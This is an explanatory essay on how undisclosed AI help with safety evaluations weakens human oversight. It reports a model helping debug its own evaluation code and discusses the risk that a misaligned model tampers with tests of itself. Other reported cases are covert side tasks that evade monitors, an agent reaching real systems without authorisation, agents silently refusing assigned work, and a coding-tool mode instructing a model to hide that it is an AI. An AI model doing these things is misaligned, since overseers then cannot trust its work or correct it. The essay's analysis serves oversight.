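# Undisclosed AI assistance in safety-critical research and its effect on human oversight

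## What undisclosed AI assistance is and why reviewers need to know about it

Undisclosed AI assistance is the use of an AI system to produce or change work without telling the people who rely on it. It can happen wherever people write, program or analyse data, but the stakes are higher in safety-critical research, where someone uses the results to decide whether a product is safe enough to release. For example, the companies that build the most capable AI models test each new model for dangerous abilities before a major release, and they increasingly use AI to build and run the tests.

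In early 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, voluntarily disclosed in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that staff had used the model "extensively" to debug its own evaluation infrastructure. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and the reasons for release. Evaluation infrastructure is the code that runs a safety test, scores the answers and summarises the results. Without this disclosure, readers would have seen the same scores and conclusion, but would not have known that the model had helped debug the code behind them.

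### Terms

AI assistance ranges from editing a sentence to running a whole experiment. Disclosure means telling the people who rely on a piece of work what AI did in it, and a good disclosure is specific. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) named the model he had used for his essay, listed its tasks, such as finding legal precedents and recalling words he could only define, and stated that people had written all the prose. Readers of that statement know to check the facts for AI errors. *How to Craft the Right Language AI Policy For Your Research Group* (2026) argues that it is more useful to ask how AI took part in the work than whether it did.

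Provenance is the record of who or what produced a piece of work, with which tools, and who checked it. Unlike disclosure, it can exist without anyone choosing to report it, because many AI tools can keep a session log that automatically records what a person asked and what the tool did. Trattner (2026), in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, wants researchers to keep a short record as they work, because journals ask whether they used AI but not which choices it shaped.

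Concealment is a form of non-disclosure in which someone knowingly hides AI assistance from a person who would want to know about it. A programmer who accepts an AI tool's suggestions all day and never thinks to mention it is not concealing anything.

Finally, human review is a check by a person who understands the work well enough to reject it and has the authority to do so. A check by someone who cannot follow the code, or who has no power to delay the release, does not count as human review.

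### Who is in the dark, and about what

AI help can stay hidden from colleagues who review the work, the employer, outside assessors or the public. Outside assessors now work closely with some developers. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from the inside.

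These audiences often know different things. An employer may have logs of every request its staff make to an AI tool, while a colleague sees only the finished code. Or a whole team may know about the AI use because everyone works that way, while the assessor who receives the final report does not. In its statement about Opus 4.6, Anthropic informed the public in general terms but did not identify the scripts the model had changed, which a colleague or an assessor would need to know.

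Researchers can disclose that AI did the work and still hide that nobody checked it. At a company that urges its staff to use AI, they have little reason to hide that they used it, but a researcher can label a script as AI-written and still let a colleague assume that someone has read it. Anthropic raised this possibility in the same system card, warning that teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

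Public statements about AI use often blur the difference between disclosing it and overseeing it. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026), which sorts the disclosures in computer science papers by content, counts a statement as evidence of human oversight only if the authors say what they contributed or that they checked the AI's output. Taking "full responsibility" does not qualify. In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, Pennock (2026) likewise treats overseeing the AI, disclosing its contribution and answering for the result as separate duties. A scientist can therefore disclose AI use but neglect to oversee it, which in safety work is usually more dangerous than failing to disclose it. For example, a scoring script that AI wrote and a competent person then tested against hand-marked answers is probably safer than one that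 a tired person wrote alone.

### From a test to a release decision

A safety evaluation is a test of whether an AI model has dangerous abilities or behaves badly. Its result passes through several hands before it affects a release:

1. **Test design.** Researchers choose the tasks and decide what counts as success.
2. **Code.** Someone writes the harness, the software that gives the model its instructions and tools and runs the tasks.
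3. **Scoring.** A grader, usually more code or another AI model, marks each attempt.
4. **Analysis.** Someone turns the marks into rates and comparisons.
5. **Report.** The team writes up what it found and what it thinks the findings mean.
6. **Internal review.** Other staff criticise the report.
7. **Decision.** Senior people decide whether to release the model and with which safeguards.

The harness also saves a transcript of every attempt. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a transcript as the complete record of an attempt, including the model's outputs, reasoning and tool use.

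Specialist teams at Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 and summarised their findings, a separate team criticised the summary, and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive chose the level of safeguards. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. In both companies, the people who make the final decision work from a report or a recommendation, several steps removed from the code that graded the model's answers.

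Besides test scores, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists outside research, expert consultation and monitoring after release among its sources of evidence. Anthropic relied mainly on staff impressions and an internal survey to assess Opus 4.6 on automated AI research, one of the abilities it tracks, because the model had roughly reached the limits of the benchmark tasks. Other evidence may therefore expose a wrong score before it leads to harm, but nobody can count on that.

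### An invented example

In this invented example, a developer wants to know how often its new model can break into a simulated company network. The team designs 200 tasks, each with a secret string hidden somewhere in the network. The model succeeds if it finds and reports the string. The developer's policy requires extra safeguards if the model succeeds at 10% or more of the tasks.

A researcher who is short of time asks an AI coding tool to write the scoring script. The script can only read answers that consist of the string alone. If the model reports the string inside a sentence, an error handler that the tool added to keep the script running records the attempt as a failure. The model finds the string in 40 tasks, or 20%, but answers in a sentence in 32 of them. The script counts only the other eight as successes, so the measured rate is 4%.

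The AI tool also wrote tests for the script. They all pass because each one gives the script a bare string. The tool then draws the chart and drafts a paragraph describing the ability as low, and the researcher pastes both into the report. Internal reviewers argue about the choice of tasks but accept the 4% figure, and the leadership releases the model without the extra safeguards.

Scoring faults like this one are fairly common, and people make them without AI assistance. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* describes a benchmark that expected the answer "$5" and marked "5 dollars" and "$5.00" as wrong. In a larger case reported by Anthropic, its model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether an AI agent can reproduce published research. One of the company's researchers then found that the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some task descriptions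 were ambiguous, and that nobody could reproduce certain tasks exactly. The score rose to 95% after repairs, but part of the rise came from a change to the scaffold, the software through which the model acts, which Anthropic had made less restrictive. Princeton HAL's *CORE-Bench Hard*, the benchmark's public leaderboard, attributes a drastic improvement to the scaffold, especially once people had corrected a few grading errors by hand.

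A developer has a more obvious reason to investigate a low score on a test of useful skills than on a test of dangerous ones, where a low score looks like good news. But according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, developers' safety policies commonly promise evaluations that do not underestimate a model's abilities, and the invented script underestimates them by a factor of five.

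What each audience could catch depends partly on what it knows about the script:

| Who is checking | Without knowing how the code was made | Knowing that AI wrote the script and its tests, and that nobody read them |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague | Sees tidy code and passing tests, and may assume the author chose the error handler on purpose | Has reason to distrust the tests, ask what the handler catches and mark some answers by hand |
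| Employer | Can question the tasks and the reasoning, but takes 4% as a fact | Can refuse the figure until a person has compared scores with transcripts |
| Outside assessor | Can find the fault by chance while sampling transcripts, if the company shares them | Can ask for those transcripts first, and for other scripts from the same tool |
| Public | Can compare 4% with other published scores | Can trust the figure less, but cannot correct it |

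A careful colleague could find the fault without knowing that AI had played a part in it. The script recorded 192 failures, but 32 were actually successes, so anyone who read a dozen randomly chosen transcripts marked as failures would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one that was mislabelled. Anthropic recommends this kind of reading and says its own staff do not take scores at face value without it. The UK's AI Security Institute increasingly reads transcripts too, according to *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*. But reading takes time and a release may involve dozens of tests, so knowing where AI was used helps a reviewer decide which transcripts to read.

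Methodological faults in AI-generated research can be hard to detect from the finished paper alone. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) used a language model to check for such faults in the output of two systems that carry out machine-learning research and write it up without human help. The auditor was right 51% of the time, close to chance, when it had only the final paper, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. The auditor was an AI and it improved because it saw the records, so the result does not establish that human reviewers do better when they are only told that AI was involved.

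### Three reasons provenance matters

**The author may not understand the work.** Reviewers rely on authors more than they may realise. If a line of code looks odd, they ask the author about it, and the answer often exposes the mistake. This doesn't work if the author never studied the line. Luo and colleagues found that both AI systems they studied sometimes invented datasets, or used only part of the data they were given, and didn't say so in the papers they wrote. A person who put their name to such a paper could describe the method in good faith and be wrong about what had been run.

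The kind of fault matters too. *AIRA* (2026), a proposed method for inspecting AI-generated code, argues that such code tends to fail quietly, for example by suppressing an error and continuing to run, and that reviewers used to human code do not look for this. The argument rests on a pattern that engineers report, but some measurements support it. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which 35% of AI-generated code was less robust than human code, mostly because it lacked checks for unusual conditions. Models have improved much since then, so the percentage is a poor guide to current tools.

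**One model's errors may recur across many pieces of work.** If the tool in the invented example wrote the scoring scripts for five other tests, the same error handler may be in all of them. A team that keeps provenance records can look up those scripts, but otherwise it has to rely on someone remembering which ones the tool wrote.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI agents from several companies write the same missile-defence program to measure how far the results shared faults. They then ran a million random inputs through the 48 versions that had passed a screening test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent. The shared failures came from a few bugs, many of them in places where the specification was hard or ambiguous. Human programmers showed the same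 pattern in Knight and Leveson's original 1986 experiment, but a whole department can now use the same AI to write its programs.

Using a different model for the second opinion helps, but less than it would if models failed independently. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, combined programs by majority vote. Groups of five from different models achieved 44% of the improvement expected from independent failures, and groups from a single model achieved less than 30%. Outside code, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, against 33% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate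 models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that more capable models share more mistakes.

Looking inside the models does not seem to help either. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compares models' written verdicts on factual claims with verdicts that researchers extracted from the models' internal activity. The extracted verdicts were more accurate, but their errors overlapped across models at least as much as those in the written verdicts. A reviewer who plans to have AI check the scoring script therefore needs to know which model wrote it, and should still expect a different model to miss some of the same errors.

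**A model may influence tests of itself or of a closely related model.** Anthropic's statement about Opus 4.6 was prompted by the worry that a model with bad aims could tamper with the code that measures it. Anthropic judged the risk insignificant in that case, partly because it had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent aims in the model. This reasoning is partly circular, since the model had helped to debug the tests and analyse their results, but Anthropic also drew on outside testers and on its general view of how its training methods work.

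The problem can arise without bad aims. Kim and colleagues had models grade other models and found that the graders overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, because they accepted wrong answers they would also have given. Developers use models as graders too. *Claude Opus 4.6*, an unofficial guide to that model, records that the model was one of the AI judges that graded mathematical proofs by its successor, Claude Mythos Preview. That test measured mathematical ability, not danger, but readers of any such score would want to know who the judges were.

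### Why people might keep quiet

If provenance is this useful, the researcher in the invented example had good reason to mention the AI tool. The usual explanations for not mentioning it are credit, job security and vague rules. A researcher who wants credit for the script may suspect that people will think less of it, or of its author, if they know about the tool. This is mostly a reason to hide it from colleagues and managers, whose opinions decide promotions. Someone worried about job security hides AI use from the employer in particular, for fear of showing that a machine could do the job.

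Under vague rules, even researchers with nothing to hide may not disclose their AI use. Few researchers list their spell-checker or statistics package, and it is not obvious whether they should list an AI tool that completes half a line of code. Clearer rules would prevent much of this, but they would do less about the other two motives, since a researcher who fears losing their job has a reason to break even a clear rule.

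## What AI developers report about AI's part in their own safety work

Companies have some of the same reasons to keep quiet as their staff do, but a few AI developers have published a good deal about how much of their own work AI now does. They disclosed this voluntarily and chose what to include, so the documents cannot show what went unreported. Most of the published detail comes from Anthropic, perhaps only because it publishes more than its competitors.

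### How much of the work AI does

As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase, according to the company's June 2026 article *When AI builds itself*. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding tool, Claude Code.

Anthropic's 80% figure is the share of code lines reaching production that it can attribute to Claude. The company considers this conservative because its attribution system has gaps and because other software automatically generated some of the remaining lines. Its leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but they also count scripts and experimental code. A scoring script for a safety test could easily be code of that kind, which the 80% figure excludes.

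Neither figure measures how closely anyone read the code. Code counts toward Claude's share whether an engineer studied every line before merging it or only glanced at it. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since lines of code measure quantity, not quality. But quantity is what matters for review, because someone has to read all that code or choose to leave some of it unread.

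In March 2026 Anthropic also polled 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the model Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller. Many respondents may not have thought hard about the question, and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has found that developers can overestimate how much AI speeds them up.

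By mid-August 2026, coding agents in OpenAI's research organisation were working 3.1 workdays for each workday of human labour, according to the company's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026). Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the staff's working time. OpenAI sorted the agents' output into six phases of research: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Use grew in every phase between January and August, although high-level planning remained a very small part of that use.

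Those phases include most of the steps between a safety test and a release decision. Agents help write code, run evaluations, analyse experiments and communicate findings. But neither OpenAI's September report nor Anthropic's article separates safety work from other work, so outsiders cannot tell whether the people who test for dangerous abilities use AI more or less than their colleagues.

The agents also fail often enough that someone needs to check them. OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated that in October agents completed, without human help, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported that the figure for tasks of four to eight hours was 35%, up from 13%. Agents did well at monitoring training runs (79%)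 and badly at writing the code that serves a model to users (25%). OpenAI's figures include no rate for writing a scoring script.

AI also helped produce some of these measurements. In September OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide whether an agent had succeeded, and left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. Anthropic had Claude judge whether Claude Code sessions had succeeded, and reported a 76% success rate on the most open-ended tasks in May 2026. Because both companies disclosed this, readers can allow for the possibility that the judging model misses the same errors as the model it judges.

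AI use is very uneven, so averages are a poor guide to any one colleague's work, and two colleagues' reports could have involved very different amounts of AI. In August the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges developers, and the person at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November the heaviest users were spending up to $23,000 a day.

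Colleagues may also be losing an informal way to learn those histories. OpenAI noticed fewer questions in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for technical help. Several teams saw attendance fall at their office hours, and one stopped holding them. An Anthropic employee said small favours between colleagues, such as help with a script, used to create "a little mutual awareness", and that Claude replaces those favours. Someone who helps fix a script learns something about how it works and who understands it. If the author asks Claude instead, the reviewer may be the first other person to see the script.

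### Who reviews the code

At Anthropic, Claude may both write a code change and be the first to review it. An automated Claude reviewer checks proposed changes for bugs, security flaws and other defects before they can be merged. Anthropic later tested this reviewer on bugs that had already caused incidents on its public chat site, claude.ai, and found that it would have stopped about one in three of them from reaching production.

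Those bugs had already got past whatever checks the company had at the time, so catching a third of them is an improvement, though the reviewer would still have missed the rest. The test also used bugs that had caused incidents, which people tend to notice. A scoring script that reports 4% instead of 20% causes no outage and might never be recorded as an incident, so the result is weak evidence about how well the reviewer protects safety evaluations.

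People still review code at Anthropic, but the company describes this review as a new bottleneck because staff cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it. In April 2026, for example, Claude produced more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the fixes a person read.

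In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, inferred from a later Anthropic document that people no longer do most of the company's internal code reviews. This is his reading, not a statement by Anthropic. The company could easily settle the matter by publishing the share of merged changes that a person had read, ideally with a separate figure for evaluation code.

### The Opus 4.6 passage

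Anthropic states in its *System Card* (2026), under the heading "On evaluation integrity under time pressure", that Claude Opus 4.6 helped to debug its own evaluation infrastructure. Staff also used the model to analyse results and fix problems. Anthropic presents this as part of a wider change in which evaluation increasingly depends on the models being evaluated.

Anthropic gave two reasons for seeing no significant risk here of tampering by a misaligned model, meaning one with aims its developer did not intend. It believes its current training practices are unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent aims, and it had found no evidence of such aims in this model.

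The objection to the second reason is that successful tampering would also have left Anthropic with no evidence. Probability theory makes this more exact. The odds that a model is dangerous, after tests that found nothing, are:

odds before testing × (chance of finding nothing if the model is dangerous ÷ chance of finding nothing if it is safe)

Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 1% chance of being dangerous before testing, and that sound tests expose a dangerous model 90% of the time and never flag a safe one. If the tests find nothing, the chance that the model is dangerous falls to about 0.1%. If tampering makes the tests expose a dangerous model only 45% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 0.55%. If tampering always works, the chance stays at 1%, because the tests would find nothing whether or not the model was dangerous.

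So the more effectively the model could tamper, the more the circularity weakens the evidence, which becomes worthless only in the extreme case.

The best reply to the objection uses this point. Shortly after the system card, Anthropic published its *Sabotage Risk Report*, a longer argument about Opus 4.6. Part of the report covers what to expect before any testing, based on experience with earlier models, what the training rewards, and how hard it is to produce a model that is coherently or subtly misaligned. In the illustration, this is a reason to start below 1%. The *Sabotage Risk Report* also argues that Opus 4.6 was unable to undermine the alignment assessment, partly because it was not reliable enough at complex tasks. This is a reason to think the tests kept most of their power.

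Some of the evidence also came from separate tests of the model by the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and Andon Labs. Anthropic also used reports from a trial among its staff and its own exploratory analysis of a trial that outside users had opted into. Tampering with Anthropic's evaluation scripts would not have changed what the outside testers and the staff saw.

This reply is fairly strong for Opus 4.6 but will probably weaken with later models. Experience with earlier models comes from earlier tests, and AI may have helped with some of those too. People must have built most of the early tests themselves, since Claude wrote very little of Anthropic's merged code before 2025, but each new model is separated from those tests by a longer series of later ones.

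The claim that a model is unable to tamper also won't hold indefinitely. In the same system card, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had become better at completing suspicious side tasks without automated monitors noticing, though not enough to affect the release decision. By August 2026, its argument about newer models relied heavily on the claim that they were unlikely to have strong covert abilities. As thezvi notes, Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if that one were false.

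The strength of a claim like "we found no evidence" also depends on how well the company searched. In January 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to another organisation's real systems. The incident is poor evidence of dangerous, coherent aims, because Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, and a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. But the incident was serious, and Anthropic discovered it only in August, six months after publishing the model's system card, as it explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

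Another weakness, besides circularity, is that both reasons in the system card concern the model's aims, but models can damage infrastructure without planning to deceive their developers. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down the service that ran its training environments and restored it with much tighter restrictions. thezvi argues that most of the harm in that episode was incidental, and criticises Anthropic for concentrating on deliberate harm.

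A model can also make ordinary coding mistakes, like the error handler in the invented example, without having bad aims. Anthropic's reassurance about the model's aims therefore doesn't address such mistakes, which fall under its warning about code that teams don't fully understand.

The system card's changelog contains some examples of faulty measurement. Within about a month of publication, Anthropic lowered the model's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, from 53.1% to 53.0%, and on BrowseComp, a web research test, from 83.97% to 83.73%. An improved system for detecting cheating had found instances that the original missed. The changes are tiny, and both tests measure useful abilities. But the changelog does not record who or what wrote the original detection code, so a reader cannot tell whether it was among the code that Claude had helped to debug.

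Anthropic said in February that it was monitoring the risk and developing mitigations. Its August risk report lists eight ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe, two of which are broad and targeted undermining of safety research. The report also includes a plan to keep central logs of all critical AI development. The system card did not specify which evaluation code the model had changed, and such logs could eventually make it possible to find out.

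### Mistakes that surfaced late

A risk report is a developer's periodic written argument about how much risk its models pose. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the period up to 15 July, describes several failures in the company's own processes. In one of them, Claude agents refused to do parts of a task that staff had assigned to them, and the people in charge did not notice. A manual review found the omission three days later, according to a Benzinga news report carried by the trading platform Webull.

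Work that an agent has left undone is harder to spot than work it has done badly, because there is no faulty line for a reviewer to find. In the invented example, a reviewer who distrusted the scoring script could have read it. If an agent had silently skipped 30 of the 200 tasks, every remaining line could have been correct. The staff in Anthropic's case needed to know which parts the agents had finished. Being told that AI did the work would not have helped, because they already knew that.

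The agents may have been right to refuse. Anthropic wants its models to decline some requests, and the Opus 4.6 system card has a section on refusals to assist with AI safety research. The failure was that the people relying on the result didn't know about the refusal. The three-day delay also shows that a record of an agent's actions can't protect anyone until someone reads it.

The January incident came to light in a similar way. In July 2026, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. It used AI agents for the search because there were too many transcripts to read quickly and it wanted to disclose any incidents soon. It reported three incidents on 30 July. But the search had missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Anthropic found this set in August while assembling material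 to share with METR, and it contained the fourth incident, the one from January.

As in February, staff had used AI for safety work because time was short. Anthropic discovered the gap during routine preparation of files for an outsider, not by rechecking the AI's search. It might have found the missing transcripts anyway, but the episode suggests that outside assessors can improve a company's records before reading any of them.

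Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It reported that an initial scan picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. The wider search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Checking whether a search finds known cases is a sensible test, though four cases is a small number. Claude was also looking for misconduct by other Claude models, and models from the same company tend to share mistakes.

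The risk report describes another such investigation. For eleven months, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons had not been running on the platforms where outside contractors gave feedback on its models, and the contractors generated about 133 million exchanges in that time. Claude Sonnet 5 read everything people had typed and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Most of these came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate tests of the models' safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

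This disclosure is unusually good because it names the model, the task, the number of flags and the number of transcripts that people read, so a reader can see what the human check was able to find. People who read flagged transcripts will discover false alarms, but to find out how much misuse Claude missed, they would also have to read a sample of the transcripts it did not flag. Anthropic cautiously concluded from the incident that it was now more likely to have other, similar problems it did not know about.

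### Claude's review of the risk report

Anthropic also had a copy of Claude Mythos 5 review the draft of the report's section on misalignment. It gave the model access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, left out or redacted too much of what the company knew. The review took 24 minutes.

Claude first noted its conflict of interest as a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models. It judged the section candid and largely faithful but made three criticisms, which The Next Web summarises. One part was "more reassuring than the full record supports". A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data. Anthropic had also redacted an entire incident that Claude considered among the most informative about the models' alignment, although it could have published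 an abstract version.

The review also revealed that senior people had disagreed about whether to raise the official risk level from "very low" to "low". Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that, with more time, the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail, but it published the report without doing so.

These criticisms are useful to outside readers because they are specific, two of them concern facts the public could not have known, and publishing them had no obvious benefit for the company. The leaked evaluations are particularly relevant because a model trained on a test may get a misleading score on it.

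But the review is weak evidence that the report is right. Mythos 5 was one of the models under assessment, so if it had bad aims, it would have had a reason to approve the draft. Even without bad aims, it could have missed the same problems the draft missed. Anthropic also chose what to ask the model, what it could access and whether to publish its answer. The review's speed is little evidence of how thorough it was, because a model can read a great deal in 24 minutes, but readers do not know which of the company's files it opened.

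Anthropic was at least right to label the review as Claude's. If it had presented the same three criticisms as an "internal review", readers would probably have pictured a sceptical colleague who could delay publication. Claude could not delay publication, so its review was advice by the definition used for human review.

### What METR could check

METR examined parts of Anthropic's risk reports several times in 2026, with different degrees of access. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of the sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6. It also used the system card, outside research, its own measurements of the length of tasks the model could complete, and early results from several unpublished tests.

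METR's measurements did not depend on the code that Opus 4.6 had helped to debug, but Anthropic's figures in the system card may have. A reviewer who takes a published score as given can judge whether it supports the conclusion, but cannot detect an error in the script that calculated it.

Even so, a review of the argument alone can be useful. In its February risk report, Anthropic concluded that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research and development. In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR had some non-public material, but a careful reader can find a gap between evidence and conclusion without seeing any code. When it published the review, METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response to the process.

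The reviewers had much narrower access for the October review of the August report. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication or redact any of the text, but it redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after the company's comments but kept its conclusions.

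The reviewers took on the work before Anthropic published an update on independent evaluators, and they did not have the access to information that the update describes, though they expected different terms for future reviews. They may still have learned things from the internal copy that ordinary readers could not, since Anthropic redacted at least one whole incident from the public version.

The reviewers, Jurkovic and colleagues, could not tell from the report whether the analysis behind it was sound. If AI had introduced a mistake into a table and the staff who wrote the report had missed it, the reviewers would have seen only the finished table.

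METR had far more information in November, when Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted information.

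With this access, METR reached a different view from Anthropic's on how much AI had contributed. Anthropic's policy treats it as an early warning if automated research doubles the pace of AI progress. The company said in August that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold by July. Outsiders can therefore dispute a company's account of how much it relies on AI even when the company is trying to measure this, but they need internal data to do so well.

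These reviews took place because Anthropic agreed to them. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can request an external review of a risk report, but had not done so when the August report came out.

### A safety study that AI ran openly

In April 2026 Anthropic published a study of AI assistance in alignment research. The company gave a group of Claude agents an open research problem, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings with one another.

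The study measured success on a scale with two fixed ends. The floor was the score that the weak supervisor achieved alone, and the ceiling was the score of the strong model after training on correct answers. The result is the share of the gap that a method recovers:

(score achieved − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

If the floor were 60 points and the ceiling 80, for instance, a method that reached 70 would recover half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97% over 800 hours of combined work and used about $18,000 of computing. Anthropic adds that the method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size it uses in its products. The agents designed every experiment, but Anthropic notes that people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric.

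That description helps a reviewer check the work. People wrote the rubric, so the agents did not set the standard by which Anthropic judged them. A sceptic would start by looking for ways to score well on the rubric without solving the problem. The agents' method transferred poorly to larger models, which is a reason to suspect that it fitted the test setting too closely.

By contrast, the Opus 4.6 system card gives a single paragraph to AI's help with the evaluation code, although that help could have affected many of the scores in the document. The help was background to the results, and researchers have much less reason to mention background work, such as fixing a script under deadline pressure, than to describe AI's role in a study whose main finding is that AI can do the research.

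## How AI authorship of code is marked, removed or left out

Anthropic could estimate Claude's share of its merged code only because it had some record of which changes Claude wrote. Outsiders cannot inspect that record, but public software projects publish similar ones, and researchers have measured how often those records mention AI.

### How code records its authors

Most programmers store their code with Git, software that keeps a history of saved changes, called commits. Each commit contains the altered lines, an author's name, a date and a message describing the change. Git takes the author's name from the settings of the computer that makes the commit, so if an AI agent commits from a programmer's laptop, Git records the programmer as the author unless someone has configured it differently.

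A commit message can end with trailers, which are labelled lines in a fixed format. Programmers use the "Co-authored-by" trailer to credit a second person. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) describes how some AI coding tools now add one for themselves. Claude Code, for instance, might add "Co-Authored-By: Claude Opus 4.6". Other agents, such as Devin, commit from their own accounts.

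Contributors usually propose commits to a shared project through a pull request, which bundles the commits with a description. The project's maintainers read it, ask for any changes, and merge or reject it. A contributor can mention AI in the description, the commit messages or both, so someone who later reads only the commits may miss a disclosure that the maintainers saw.

All of these marks are optional. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, note that Claude Code lets users replace its attribution with any text, and that Cursor lets users and administrators switch its trailer off. In the Visual Studio Code editor, the default for crediting Copilot as co-author changed in three consecutive releases. *Agentic Much?* (2026) concludes that users can disable all the traces it reviews, including trailers, configuration files and branch names.

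### The "undercover mode" in Claude Code

On 30 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally included a debugging file in version 2.1.88 of Claude Code. According to *Inside Claude Code* (2026), an article from deeplearning.ai, Chaofan Shou of the blockchain startup Solayer Labs used the file to recover more than 512,000 lines of source code. Shou announced the find on 31 March. Developers soon began examining the code and found a feature called undercover mode.

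The mode, contained in a file of about 90 lines, gave Claude Code extra instructions for writing commit messages and pull request descriptions. *Diving into Claude Code's Source Code Leak*, by Engineer's Codex, reports that these instructions prohibited references to Anthropic's model codenames and internal Slack channels. Botcrawl describes a screenshot in which they also prohibited unreleased version numbers and the names of internal projects and tools. In a Hacker News discussion, the user mzajc quoted the lines that ruled out co-author trailers, the phrase "Claude Code" and "any mention that you are an AI".

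According to the programming blog AkitaOnRails (2026), the mode applied only to Anthropic's employees, whom the software recognised by the user type "ant". Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic's Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* describes the feature without mentioning this restriction, so readers could think the software hid its involvement for every customer. For employees, the mode came on automatically unless the repository, which stores a project's code and history, was on an internal list. They could force it on anywhere but had no setting to force it off.

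Anthropic may have been protecting trade secrets. A comment at the top of the file gave this as the purpose, and it makes sense because employees test unreleased models, and a standard co-author line could reveal a model's name before its launch. *Inside Claude Code* suggests that the mode may also have protected work with partners that Anthropic had not announced. Several Hacker News users thought the reaction was overblown, partly because any customer could already turn attribution off.

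The other reading is that Anthropic was hiding AI authorship from the maintainers who would review the code. Kilo, which sells a competing tool, reports in *Claude Code Source Leak* that critics objected to an instruction to write commit messages "as a human developer would". Kim (2026), in *The Claude Code Source Leak*, one of the first detailed analyses, accepted the need to hide codenames but wrote that "having the AI actively pretend to be human is a different thing."

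Both readings can be true, since the first is about Anthropic's purpose and the second is about the effect on maintainers. But the instructions removed more than their stated purpose of keeping models secret required. Claude Code was already a public product, and a line such as "written with AI assistance" would not have revealed a codename. The extra removals could easily have been carelessness, because the simplest way to keep a model's name out of a co-author line is to delete the line.

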